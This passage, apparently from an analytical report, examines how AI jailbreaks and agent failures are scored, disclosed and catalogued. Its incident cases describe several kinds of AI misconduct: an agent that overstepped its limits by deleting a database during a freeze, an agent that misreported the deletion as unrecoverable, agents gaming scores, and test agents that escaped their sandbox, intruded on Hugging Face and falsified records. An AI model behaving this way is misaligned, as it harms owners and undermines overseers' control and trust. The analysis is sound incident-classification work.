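- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Reviewers can raise the score if the formula underestimates the danger, for example because no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak's overall score is 0.

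Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw found in 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner can detect the flaw. A jailbreak's score can therefore fall over time even if nobody fixes anything.

The rule is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, but a new jailbreak may score 0 if a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help, even though both models are unsafe. The choice of baseline also matters to the company doing the scoring. Anthropic's testing found that several less capable models could reproduce the demonstrations that led to the Fable 5 restrictions, a finding that would favor a low score for that jailbreak.

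The discoverability rule gives a technique 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it secret and the maximum score if it is public. This describes the immediate risk correctly, but it means that publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity score, which gives developers another argument for secrecy.

Resilient Cyber objects that a general score leaves out where the model is used. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. The newsletter also argues that companies should not own the scale used to grade their products. It recommends the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a nonprofit software-security group, which covers data poisoning and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks. Its author is a founding member of AIVSS and so has an interest in promoting it, but the point about ownership is good. AIVSS was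 still at version 0.8 in July 2026.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. It grades them on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria resemble Anthropic's, so the companies may be converging on one approach, though they would still have designed it themselves.

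### Reporting flaws that are not security flaws

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) took a more direct approach by widening the meaning of "vulnerability". It has three classes: security, which covers attacks such as data poisoning and model theft; ethics, which covers problems such as discrimination and misinformation; and performance, which covers matters such as accuracy and changes in the data a model receives. AVID files the sentiment program under ethics, specifically bias and group fairness. AVID can therefore record flaws that CVE leaves out, and its entries don't have to involve an attacker.

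Few people seem to have submitted flaws to it or looked them up, so having a category for every kind of flaw is probably little help. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, two of them from 2025. The report on the sentiment program has a 2025 number, but its source is a tweet from March 2022.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, focused on the reporting process rather than the database. They pointed out that people who found harmful behavior in AI had no structured way to report it, while software security had a well-established one. They proposed extending disclosure to flaws of all kinds.

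In 2025, Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors developed this into a fuller proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard flaw reports, protection for the people who file them, and a way to reach every affected developer. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) explains that a report about a model's output should include how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. This handles intermittent flaws better than a CVE record does. "The model insulted a user" is hard to act on, but if the report says that the model insulted the user in 12 of 200 conversations about immigration, a developer can try to reproduce the problem and check whether a fix lowers the rate.

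The authors also wanted a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports to everyone concerned. According to Myers, they were planning a prototype website at the time and discussing a pilot of the center with partners. The website became FLARE-AI, a free tool that Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released in July 2026 (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Its developers studied 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, according to their paper, *FLARE-AI*. A user answers a few questions, and the tool turns the answers into one report that can go to several developers and databases. At launch, it delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them.

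One way to report flaws is through VINCE, CERT/CC's system for coordinating disclosure. CERT/CC staff and a separate AI security team review the reports. Carnegie Mellon University says they can then contact the affected developers and issue CVE numbers where appropriate. This is probably the closest thing yet to the coordination center that Longpre and colleagues wanted. It should work well for a flaw in an agent tool that many companies have built into their products. But a biased output would still not clearly qualify for a CVE number, and CERT/CC cannot make a developer change a model.

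### What companies accept

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the large developers had very different arrangements for jailbreaks by August 2026. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Where a jailbreak report can go | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A bounty program for CBRN jailbreaks, and an open program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | The CBRN program requires acceptance and a nondisclosure agreement; the cyber program is unpaid |
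| OpenAI | A bounty program for CBRN jailbreaks | Acceptance and a nondisclosure agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and legal forms inside its products | No place to describe the method |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | No promise of a reply |
| Meta | Excluded from its vulnerability program | No separate route named |

The programs that exclude jailbreaks accept traditional security flaws, such as those that let an attacker into another user's account. OpenAI's CVE policy likewise covers traditional security flaws but excludes jailbreaks, false answers and policy bypasses, and it directs AI safety reports to other channels. For a security flaw it accepts, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within three business days, keeps it confidential while working on a fix, and then agrees on a publication date with the finder.

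Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which do not suit a disclosure program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims can be true. Anthropic's new classifier took only weeks and blocked one reported technique, but it did not end jailbreaking. The researchers' reply seems strong enough to justify a reporting channel, since a developer needs to know about a jailbreak however long the fix takes.

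They also suggest a less flattering reason, fear of liability, which McGregor also blames for companies' reluctance to share incident records. Ignoring a report can seem safer to a company than having a record of it. This incentive is plausible, but they don't show that it explains any particular company's policy. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. An overworked safety team could also have failed to respond, so this doesn't show that the company feared liability.

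Nondisclosure agreements are a problem even where companies accept reports. Anthropic's CBRN program forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks without its consent, including ones it has already fixed, and OpenAI's requires them to keep all prompts, outputs and findings confidential. Under the older norm in cybersecurity, a finder kept quiet for a few months but could still warn other affected vendors. Under these agreements, someone who finds a jailbreak that works on both companies' models may not clearly be allowed to tell the second company.

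Developers have a legitimate reason for some secrecy, since a prompt that gets a model to produce weapons instructions is dangerous in itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. But they would let researchers notify governments and other developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find and report jailbreaks themselves, so they have an interest in the outcome, but Anthropic's cyber program shows that most of their proposal is workable. It requires no nondisclosure agreement, allows publication once the timing is agreed, and lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other companies.

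Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement to share information with each other since March 2025. Under it, one member could tell the others about a jailbreak without the finder's help, but the agreement gives outside researchers no way to check whether this happened.

### Protection for people who test in good faith

Testing for a jailbreak usually means asking a model for something its terms of use forbid, so a researcher may break the rules just by testing. Safe harbor is a promise not to punish good-faith research that stays within set limits. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programs, describes safe harbor as central to the 2025 proposal. Cohen and Sherrets also back stronger legal protection for independent researchers in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. Both companies earn money from outside testing, though the researchers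 bear most of the legal risk.

Many security programs offer safe harbor, but it normally covers only research within the program's scope. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that excluding jailbreaks from scope may therefore leave the people who report them unprotected. A tester's protection can depend on how the company classifies a flaw, which the tester may not know until after reporting it.

Government guidance offers limited help. The US agencies CISA and NSA, with partners in Japan and the Netherlands, released advice on disclosure programs that covers online services as well as software makers, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. The advice explains how to set the scope of testing and handle reports, but a company still has to decide whether to include jailbreaks. In 2022, the US Justice Department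 told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. That policy was written for security flaws, so it is less clear how it would apply to someone testing a chatbot for bias. It also doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing the accounts they need for their work.

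## Failures without an attacker: whether they fit a catalog built around adversaries

AI systems can also do serious damage when nobody is attacking or testing them. In July 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to make no changes. It then wrongly reported that the deletion could not be undone. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, the source of this account, attributes the loss to the agent itself, with no attacker or exploit involved.

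The ATLAS technique Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) nearly matches this event, since it covers using an agent's tools to destroy data and files. But the entry begins "Adversaries may invoke", and this event had no adversary. Someone recording the deletion has to either leave it out of the catalog or file it under this technique and imply an attack.

### Adversary, misuse and accident

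An adversary is a person or group who deliberately tries to make a system act against the interests of its owner or users. Intent means wanting or accepting the harmful result, not just wanting the action that led to it. Misuse means using a working system for a harmful purpose, such as getting a chatbot to write fraudulent emails. An accident is harm that nobody intended.

A non-adversarial failure is harmful or unauthorized behavior by an AI system that no outside party caused on purpose. The term is broader than "accident", which describes a wrong answer better than it describes an agent that keeps trying to get around a block.

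Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, and it invents a court case that the lawyer then cites in good faith. Nobody wanted a false citation, so this is an accident. If the lawyer knew the case didn't exist and cited it to deceive the judge, it would be misuse.

An agent asked to correct one billing error might rewrite the whole billing system. This is a non-adversarial failure if the agent drifted from its task without outside prompting, but an attack if somebody planted an instruction in the code it was reading. The rewritten system could look the same either way.

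A user can also set off a fault without knowing it. For example, an office worker asks an agent to summarize some notes that include a colleague's reminder to delete last year's invoices, and the agent deletes the invoices. Technically this is the same fault as in prompt injection, because the agent followed an instruction in material it was only supposed to summarize. But the colleague was writing to a person, and nobody meant any harm.

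A customer-service agent whose score depends on closing complaints might close them all without answering them, which is an example of reward hacking. No outsider causes this failure, although the company chose the score. The behavior is more purposeful than an invented citation, because closing complaints does raise the score.

The billing and invoice cases depend on who wrote a piece of text and why, which an investigator may never find out. A catalog that sorts failures by intent therefore needs an "unknown" option.

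Published definitions don't separate security failures from safety failures by whether there was an attacker, though people often use "security" for attacks and "safety" for accidents. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a 2025 Microsoft paper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, defines a security failure as a loss of the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. It defines a safety failure as one that affects the responsible use of AI, typically by harming users or society. Under these definitions, the July 2025 deletion was a security failure because the data became unavailable, even though there was no attacker.

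### The argument against fit

The argument for keeping accidents out of an attack matrix is that each column represents an attacker's goal, and an accident has none. Filing an accident in a column would imply an attacker who didn't exist. Readers use the matrix to choose defenses, so they would choose the wrong ones.

The claim about columns correctly describes how MITRE builds ATLAS. In the data file, MITRE labels the link between a technique and its column "achieves". But some columns depend on an attacker much more than others. Reconnaissance requires one, because it means gathering information to plan an attack. Impact mostly lists results, such as destroyed data or a service that stops working, and these also happen by accident.

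Some accidental failures, such as an invented citation, have no goal. An agent that games its score is trying to get a high score, and it might use someone else's password or expand its own permissions to do so. Those steps resemble techniques in the Credential Access and Privilege Escalation columns, but the goal of a high score fits none of the 16 columns.

Filing an accident in a column implies an attacker only if readers take the column's definition literally, but they have good reason to. In Cisco's first framework, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) sorted threats into 19 objectives and defined each as a category of "adversarial intent". One of these, OB-015, covers harmful, misleading or inaccurate content, including hallucination (false output that a model presents as fact). If the definition is taken literally, a chatbot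 that makes up a court case is carrying out an attacker's plan. Chang, Saade and colleagues clearly didn't believe this, since they noted elsewhere that harmful outputs don't necessarily result from attacks.

The claim about defenses is the weakest part of the argument, at least for agents. ATLAS mitigations include giving an agent only the permissions its task requires (AML.M0026) and having a person approve its actions before it takes them (AML.M0029). Either could have prevented the July 2025 deletion, and either could also stop an attacker who had taken control of the agent. But hunting for an intruder or filtering out hostile text would not have prevented the deletion.

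The argument therefore holds for defenses that keep attackers out, but not for defenses that limit what an agent can do. Accidents don't fit the matrix as MITRE currently words it, but that doesn't mean they always need different defenses from attacks.

### How ATLAS handles hallucination

ATLAS covers hallucination as something an attacker can exploit. In Discover LLM Hallucinations (AML.T0062), the attacker asks a model for things like software packages, web addresses or company names, and notes which of the ones it names don't exist. In Publish Hallucinated Entities (AML.T0060), the attacker creates one of these made-up entities. For example, an attacker might register a package name that a model invented, fill the package with malicious code and wait for programmers to install it on the model's advice. An article from USENIX, a computing association, describes the same sequence.

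Researchers tested this by uploading an empty package called `huggingface-cli`, a name that a model had invented. They counted more than 30,000 downloads, according to PromptRiskDB. The count doesn't measure how many people a chatbot misled, because automated systems also download packages, and some people may have guessed the package name from a real command called `huggingface-cli`.

Treating hallucination this way catches a danger that a list of model errors might miss. Different models can invent the same package name, so an attacker can find the name using one model and reach people who use another. This approach also shows why checking that a package exists isn't enough, since the attacker has published one under the invented name.

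But AML.T0062 leaves out hallucinations that nobody exploits, which are probably the great majority. The lawyer's invented court case, for example, involves no package to upload or address to register. MITRE placed the technique in the Discovery column, so it describes the attacker's search for false answers. A company that wanted to record how often its chatbot gives ordinary users false answers would have no technique to file them under.

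The entries also offer limited help with defenses. MITRE's D3FEND, a catalog of defensive methods, connects attacks to defenses through the files, accounts and other digital objects that both involve. Its pages for the MITRE techniques *Discover LLM Hallucinations* and *Publish Hallucinated Entities* list no such objects yet.

MITRE ATLAS has no entries for accidents, but some of its mitigations address them. Generative AI Guardrails (AML.M0020) include comparing a model's answers with trusted sources to find unsupported claims, which could have helped the lawyer. Generative AI Model Alignment (AML.M0022) covers training a model to hallucinate less, show less bias and keep its actions within its task.

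### Keeping the catalog for attacks only

One option is to leave accidents to other catalogs. ATLAS is useful partly because defenders can use it to anticipate what an attacker might do next. An invented citation involves no attacker, so there is no next step to anticipate, and adding thousands of such errors would make the attacks harder to find.

Mixing attacks and accidents would also make counts harder to interpret. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, from the security company Sophos, classifies only attacks, dividing them into those that use AI and those that target it. Sophos argues that a 300% rise in "AI-related incidents" would be meaningless if the total combined AI-written phishing emails with coding agents that had inadvertently installed compromised packages. Sophos made this argument to separate two kinds of attack, but it seems even stronger for separating attacks from accidents.

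The main objection is that people often have to classify an event before they know whether there was an attacker. Sophos recommends using its own labels for the first stage of an investigation, then ATLAS or another taxonomy for more detail. But someone who finds a database empty can't yet tell whether an intruder, a hostile document or the agent caused the loss, so they don't know which catalog to use.

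This answer also requires another catalog that covers accidents equally well. The AI Incident Database includes accidents, but it records individual events. ATLAS is useful for planning because it lists recurring behaviors with defenses attached to each, and the database has no such list.

### Adding a branch: Cisco's change of September 2026

Cisco instead added a branch for failures without an attacker. Version 2 of its framework, released in September 2026, has a new objective called Agentic Autonomy Failures (OB-002), with eight subtechniques under three techniques:

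- **Excessive Agency (AITech-2.1):** the agent exceeds its authority, for example by skipping a required approval or using a tool that its task doesn't call for.
- **Goal Drift (AITech-2.2):** the agent changes course without being told to. It might add unauthorized work, replace its goal with another one or gradually abandon its constraints over a long session.
- **Reward Hacking (AITech-2.3):** the agent pursues the appearance of success, for example by gaming a metric or getting around a check on its work.

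These categories apply only if no outside instruction can be identified. If a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document introduced the new direction, Cisco classifies the case as Goal Hijacking (OB-001). Version 2 also moved jailbreaks into that category, because they overlap so heavily with prompt injection that experts would probably disagree about the hardest cases.

Cisco's rule separates cases by where the new direction came from, not by whether anyone meant harm. The deletion of the office worker's invoices would therefore count as Goal Hijacking, even though the reminder was innocent. This is probably the right result for choosing a defense, since an agent that reliably distinguished instructions from text it was only meant to read would have ignored both an innocent reminder and a hostile one. But it means the number of Goal Hijacking cases can't be used as a count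 of attacks.

The word "identifiable" could also lead to misclassified attacks. If a company keeps poor logs, an investigator may miss a hidden instruction and record an attack as Goal Drift, which could inflate the count of autonomy failures.

To help with borderline cases, Cisco wrote detailed specifications, which it calls constitutions, for a language model to apply. The model must judge the agent's whole sequence of actions instead of a single message. It must also distinguish a brief lapse that the agent corrects from one that continues toward harm, and a user's intervention doesn't count as self-correction. This is sensible because each step of a long task can look reasonable when the overall result isn't. But Cisco gives no figures for how consistently people or models apply the specifications, and MIT's reviewers often disagreed when classifying incidents.

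Reusing old identifiers creates a more practical problem. In version 1, OB-002 meant Jailbreak and AITech-2.1 was the jailbreak technique. Depending on the version, a record marked AITech-2.1 could therefore describe a deliberate attack or an agent exceeding its authority with no attacker. One example in Chang and colleagues uses OB-002 for data theft. Organizations need to store the version number with each code, which would have been unnecessary if Cisco had retired the old codes.

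### Classifying the database deletion

Cisco classifies the July 2025 deletion as Excessive Agency because the agent exceeded its authority and ignored a stop condition. Under Cisco's rules, the deletion is not Goal Hijacking, because nobody told the agent to delete anything.

Goal Drift could also fit, since it includes an agent gradually abandoning its constraints. To choose between them, we would need to know whether the agent was still pursuing its original task when it deleted the database, which we can't tell from Cisco's short account.

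The agent's false report is harder to classify. Reward Hacking covers the appearance of success, but this agent reported a disaster and exaggerated it. The report could have done further damage by discouraging the owner from trying to recover the data. Excessive Agency describes the deletion well, but a record with only that label would leave out the false report.

Cisco also lets reviewers remove the label for a harmful outcome if a verified rollback fully restores the data, but the breach of authority stays on the record. This seems right, because having a backup doesn't make an agent less likely to delete the database again.

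The label is most useful for choosing defenses. Cisco's suggestions include limiting an agent's access to tools, requiring approval for consequential actions and checking results independently. In this case the agent deleted the database despite instructions to freeze changes. Removing its permission to change production data would have protected the database whether or not the agent followed instructions.

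### How Microsoft's lists differ

In 2019, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft listed attacks and unintended failures in the same document. For each attack, they recorded whether it compromised confidentiality, integrity or availability, and usually how much the attacker needed to know. For all six unintended failures, they described what was compromised with the same phrase, "Safety of the system", so the list was much more informative about attacks.

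Their definition of an unintended failure was also narrow, requiring a result that was "formally correct but completely unsafe", as when a robot moves a box to the right place but knocks over a vase on the way. Hallucinations, such as an invented court case, don't fit this definition because they are not correct in any sense, and the list did not include them.

One example shows why it helps to consider failures with and without an attacker together. Researchers had studied how an attacker might alter a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but the wind knocking the sign down is more likely. A car that depends on seeing the sign could fail in either case.

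The 2025 taxonomy covers agents specifically. Microsoft's researchers interviewed outside developers to refine it (Microsoft, *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025). Bryan and colleagues list 27 failure modes, 16 under security and 11 under safety, and accidents appear under both. They list excessive agency under security, and their example is an agent that fires an employee after a manager asks for advice about the employee's poor performance.

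Two accidental database deletions appear under safety. In one, an agent deletes all entries to make room for new ones. In the other, a user who wants to remove one record tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. Both cause data loss, so they also meet the authors' definition of a security failure. The July 2025 deletion would probably go under excessive agency, and therefore under security, although the person who lost the data might see no difference between it and the other two.

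The taxonomy has no entry for reward hacking, which was on the 2019 list. The taxonomy excludes failures that agents inherit from their underlying models, unless the use of agents adds something new. But an agent can rewrite the tests that measure its work, which a chatbot without tools can't do, so reward hacking arguably deserved an entry.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) added seven failure modes, nearly all of them attacks. Examples include hidden text on a screen that misdirects an agent and a compromised agent that claims permissions it doesn't have. The main exception is an agent revealing details of its own design, which can happen just because someone asks. Microsoft also added Goal Hijacking, but its definition requires adversarial instructions, so the office worker's notes would count under Cisco's definition but not Microsoft's.

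Microsoft based this update on a year of red teaming. Red teamers act as attackers, so they will mostly find attacks, and the new list isn't evidence that accidents are rare. Some of the update's recommendations would also help with accidents, such as requiring stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

The table shows where each case would most likely go under the published definitions.

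| Case | ATLAS | Cisco | Microsoft's agent taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a court case | No technique | Inaccurate content (version 1) | Hallucinations (safety) |
| An agent rewrites the billing system unprompted | No technique | Goal Drift | Probably excessive agency (security) |
| An agent obeys a reminder in someone's notes | No technique, unless an adversary planted it | Goal Hijacking | Probably misinterpretation of instructions (safety) |
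| An agent closes complaints unanswered to raise its score | No technique | Reward Hacking | No clear entry |
| An agent deletes a database during a freeze | AML.T0101, but only with an adversary | Excessive Agency | Excessive agency (security) |

### Treating the model as the actor

Another option is to keep the attacker's columns and treat the AI system as the attacker. This works best for an agent that pursues something its owner doesn't want and tries another route when one is blocked. A defender has to anticipate such an agent's next step, much as with a human intruder, and columns such as Privilege Escalation would describe its behavior fairly well. This approach only requires deciding whether the agent is working toward the wrong result, not whether it is conscious or malicious.

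Researchers in AI control, which studies how to contain models that might work against their operators, already plan defenses this way. ATLAS also accounts for the possibility that an agent may not do what the person directing it wants. Its entry for attackers who launch their own agent inside a victim's network (AML.T0103) describes this as "a loss of control for the adversary".

The main objection is that most failures don't involve this kind of persistence. A chatbot that invents a citation is not working toward anything, and neither is an agent that misunderstands "get rid of it". Calling the model an adversary in these cases would repeat the original mistake by inventing a goal. It could also draw attention away from the people who gave the agent too much access. The July 2025 agent might have been pursuing a goal or might have made a bad decision, and the deletion alone isn't enough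 to tell which.

### Recording the effect, whatever the intent

A catalog could instead describe what happened and record the cause separately. For example, MITRE could rewrite AML.T0101 to cover any destruction of data through an agent's tools. A separate field would show whether an outsider caused it on purpose, nobody intended it, or investigators don't know. VERIS already includes errors alongside attacks in a similar way.

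Investigators could then file a case as soon as they knew what had been lost, and fill in the cause later. Defenses that work against both attacks and accidents, such as limited permissions, would need only one entry. A company could also compare how much data it lost to each. Bryan and colleagues partly take this approach by listing effects separately. One effect, agent misalignment, can result from flawed training data or a deliberate attack.

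The main objection is that the cause determines much of the response. After an attack, a company needs to find out what else the intruder reached and replace any stolen passwords, whereas after an accident it needs to find out why the agent was allowed to act. People might also leave the cause field blank, just as many entries in the AI Incident Database lack classifications. "Error" is also a crude label for agents, since it would cover both a mistyped command and an agent that carried on after repeated instructions to stop.

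Even so, this seems the best approach for the Impact column, because the effect is usually known before the cause. Cisco's three techniques could supply more precise causes than "error". The approach would not work for columns such as Reconnaissance and Resource Development, which have no accidental equivalent, so MITRE could leave those as they are.

### Starting from unsafe states

Safety engineers have an older method that doesn't begin with attackers at all. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for complex systems such as aircraft. It asks which states of a system would be dangerous and how the system could get into them. For the deleted database, an analysis might go like this:

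1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is the company's data. The hazard is a state in which the agent can change production data during a freeze.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The user instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the database, and the database's permissions determine which commands it accepts. Reports about the results go back to the user.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** A command can be dangerous because someone gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Here the agent gave a delete command during the freeze.
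4. **Explain how they could happen.** The agent might have misunderstood its task, drifted from it or followed a hidden instruction. In each case, the database's permissions failed to block the command.

The attacker appears only in the last step, as one explanation among several. The false report also fits naturally as a fault in the information returned to the user, while none of Cisco's three techniques clearly covers it.

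STPA can also find accidents in which every part works as designed, whereas failure mode and effects analysis, the method used for Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy, traditionally looks at how each part might fail and what would follow. For example, when an agent deletes old records to make room for new ones, the agent does what its objective requires and the database does what the agent commands, so the fault is in how they interact. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) makes a similar point about systems with many agents, where small errors can spread from one organization to another even if each model and tool is secure.

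However, STPA analyzes one system at a time, so it can't replace a shared catalog. An analyst needs to know how the system works, which outsiders often don't. Two companies may also describe the same hazard in different words. The analysis is harder when an agent can write its own code, because nobody can list every command it might give.

STPA also provides little information about what attackers do. It might identify a hidden instruction as one way to cause the deletion, but it wouldn't show that researchers had already hidden such instructions in calendar invitations and tool descriptions. A team could use STPA to find the dangerous states in its own product, then look up in ATLAS how an attacker might cause them.

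## How the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face would be classified

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and the agents were apparently trying to improve their score. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, dated July 9 to 13, as Schneier reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

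No outsider caused the intrusion on purpose, so it was a non-adversarial failure. But Hugging Face had good reason to treat it as an attack, because it couldn't tell that the intruder was another company's test. Both companies and a group of outside reviewers later published unusually detailed accounts, so we can follow how the classification changed as the facts came out.

### From unknown attacker to OpenAI's own agents

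Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous agent system, but the company could not identify the model behind it. The company thought an attacker might have jailbroken a commercial model or used an unrestricted open one. The disclosure referred to an "adversary" and "decoy activity", and the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls this account "the victim's view".

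OpenAI did not know what had happened either. According to OpenAI's August 26 report, it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert led its staff to investigate an ExploitGym run, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible and had been trying to obtain the test's solutions.

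The account of the motive then changed again. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) suggested that the models might not have thought of their behavior as cheating. A month later, three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a review of the agents' reasoning, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and had realized that it was out of scope and unethical. The agents seemed more interested in learning how the automated scorer worked than in stealing answers, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes them as looking for solutions.

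The labels for the agents' actions depended much less on these discoveries. After OpenAI's announcement, Deepwatch, a security company, published a list of ten techniques from ATT&CK and ATLAS. Eight of them describe activity that Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16, such as harvesting credentials (T1552), so an analyst could have recorded those eight before anyone knew whose agents were involved. The other two cover the escape from OpenAI's systems. The announcement therefore changed the actor and motive an analyst would record and added some earlier steps, but it gave no reason to relabel the steps already recorded.

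Analysts disagree on the labels. Elastic, another security company, published its own list of 11 techniques and sub-techniques, and only four entries appear on both lists. Both companies worked from public accounts, although Elastic also had Hugging Face's fuller timeline of July 27. The labels seem to have depended more on which analyst applied them than on whose agents were involved.

### The same event in six kinds of record

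Two more classifications are public. Cisco used the event as an example when it released version 2 of its taxonomy, and editors recorded it in *Incident 1604* of the AI Incident Database. In the table, "published" means someone has published a record or classification of this kind. All judgments about what each one leaves out or assumes are the author's.

| Record | What it captures | What it leaves blank | What the recorder must assert | Status |
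|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | The steps of the intrusion | Who or what chose the steps, and the final motive | An adversary with a goal at each step | Published |
| ATLAS | Entry through a dataset, and exposed credentials | The test and the pursuit of a score | An adversary attacking an AI system | Published |
| CVE | Flaws in a product, with versions and severity | Who exploited them, and why | A security flaw that somebody could exploit | Published |
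| VERIS | An external actor, hacking, the affected servers and data, and the damage | That the intruder was software taking a test | Whether the action was hacking, an error or both | Author's own |
| Cisco's taxonomy | Reward Hacking and Excessive Agency | The steps of the intrusion and the flaws used | That no outside instruction redirected the agents | Published |
| AI Incident Database | The developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and 12 reports | Whether anyone intended the harm | A single date | Published |

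The ATLAS entries fit the event only loosely. Both companies chose AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010), although the agents had uploaded the dataset themselves and Hugging Face had not obtained it from a supplier. Neither company used the two AI-specific columns. Most of the event was an ordinary intrusion, as in the Postmark theft, but here the intruder was the AI system.

### An intrusion set without a group

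Deepwatch entered "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" as an intrusion set. Threat analysts use that label for a group of attackers whose intrusions seem connected, so they can recognize the group's next intrusion. No such group was behind the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had stopped running the main model by July 25, and nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target before the test began. Someone searching a threat database for groups that attack AI companies could now find a test that went wrong listed beside spies and criminals.

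Deepwatch also attributes a purpose to the agents in some rows. Under Impair Defenses (T1562), it wrote that they mixed real actions with decoys to "confuse human responders". Hugging Face had mentioned decoys, but later accounts suggest that much of the noise was unintended. Forlini reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, and Elastic notes that the agents repeated commands that had already worked and followed skilled moves with pointless ones. Wijk and colleagues did find agents trying to falsify records of their own actions, but in the cases they saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

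Deepwatch recorded the agents' autonomy under Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059), a technique that also covers a person typing commands. It also put the technique in the Defense Evasion column, which ATT&CK no longer had. Both errors are small, but the first is hard to avoid while ATT&CK has no entry for an agent directing an operation.

Elastic avoided the intrusion-set label but still had to name an adversary, because it uses the Diamond Model, which describes an intrusion by its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. It named OpenAI's models as the adversary and counted OpenAI as a victim alongside Hugging Face, because the models had broken into OpenAI's systems too. These labels are accurate, but the four categories have no obvious place to record that OpenAI also built the models, set their task and switched off their usual safeguards.

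### The flaws got ordinary CVE records

The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, JFrog's server for software packages, which OpenAI ran on its own machines. Like the MOVEit flaw, these flaws suit the CVE format well. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirms that OpenAI reported the flaws and that JFrog released fixes for all customers. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) counted eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff in the release notes.

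The records contain almost nothing about the event. MITRE's *Potential authentication bypass leading to privilege escalation in Artifactory* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-66014, gives a severity of 8.8 and credits a named OpenAI employee as the finder. The field for how the flaw was discovered reads "UNKNOWN". JFrog's own account credits OpenAI's models with finding the flaws, but someone who read only the CVE record would take the discovery for routine research by a security engineer.

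In its August report, OpenAI identified CVE-2026-66384 as a flaw that its agents had exploited inside its own network, though they didn't use it to reach Hugging Face. The next day, the US agency CISA added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to SOCRadar (2026). Its severity score is only 5.3, so a company that patches by severity might have left it until later. The listing gives that company an equally good reason to patch sooner whether the flaw was exploited by a criminal or by an AI agent taking a test.

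### Hacking, error or both

In VERIS terms, from Hugging Face's side, an external actor hacked its servers and damaged their confidentiality and integrity. The agents read five customer datasets connected to the test, so by Verizon's definition the intrusion was a breach as well as an incident. The actor would have been recorded as "unknown" on July 16, and on July 21 the recorder could have changed that to OpenAI without changing the other fields.

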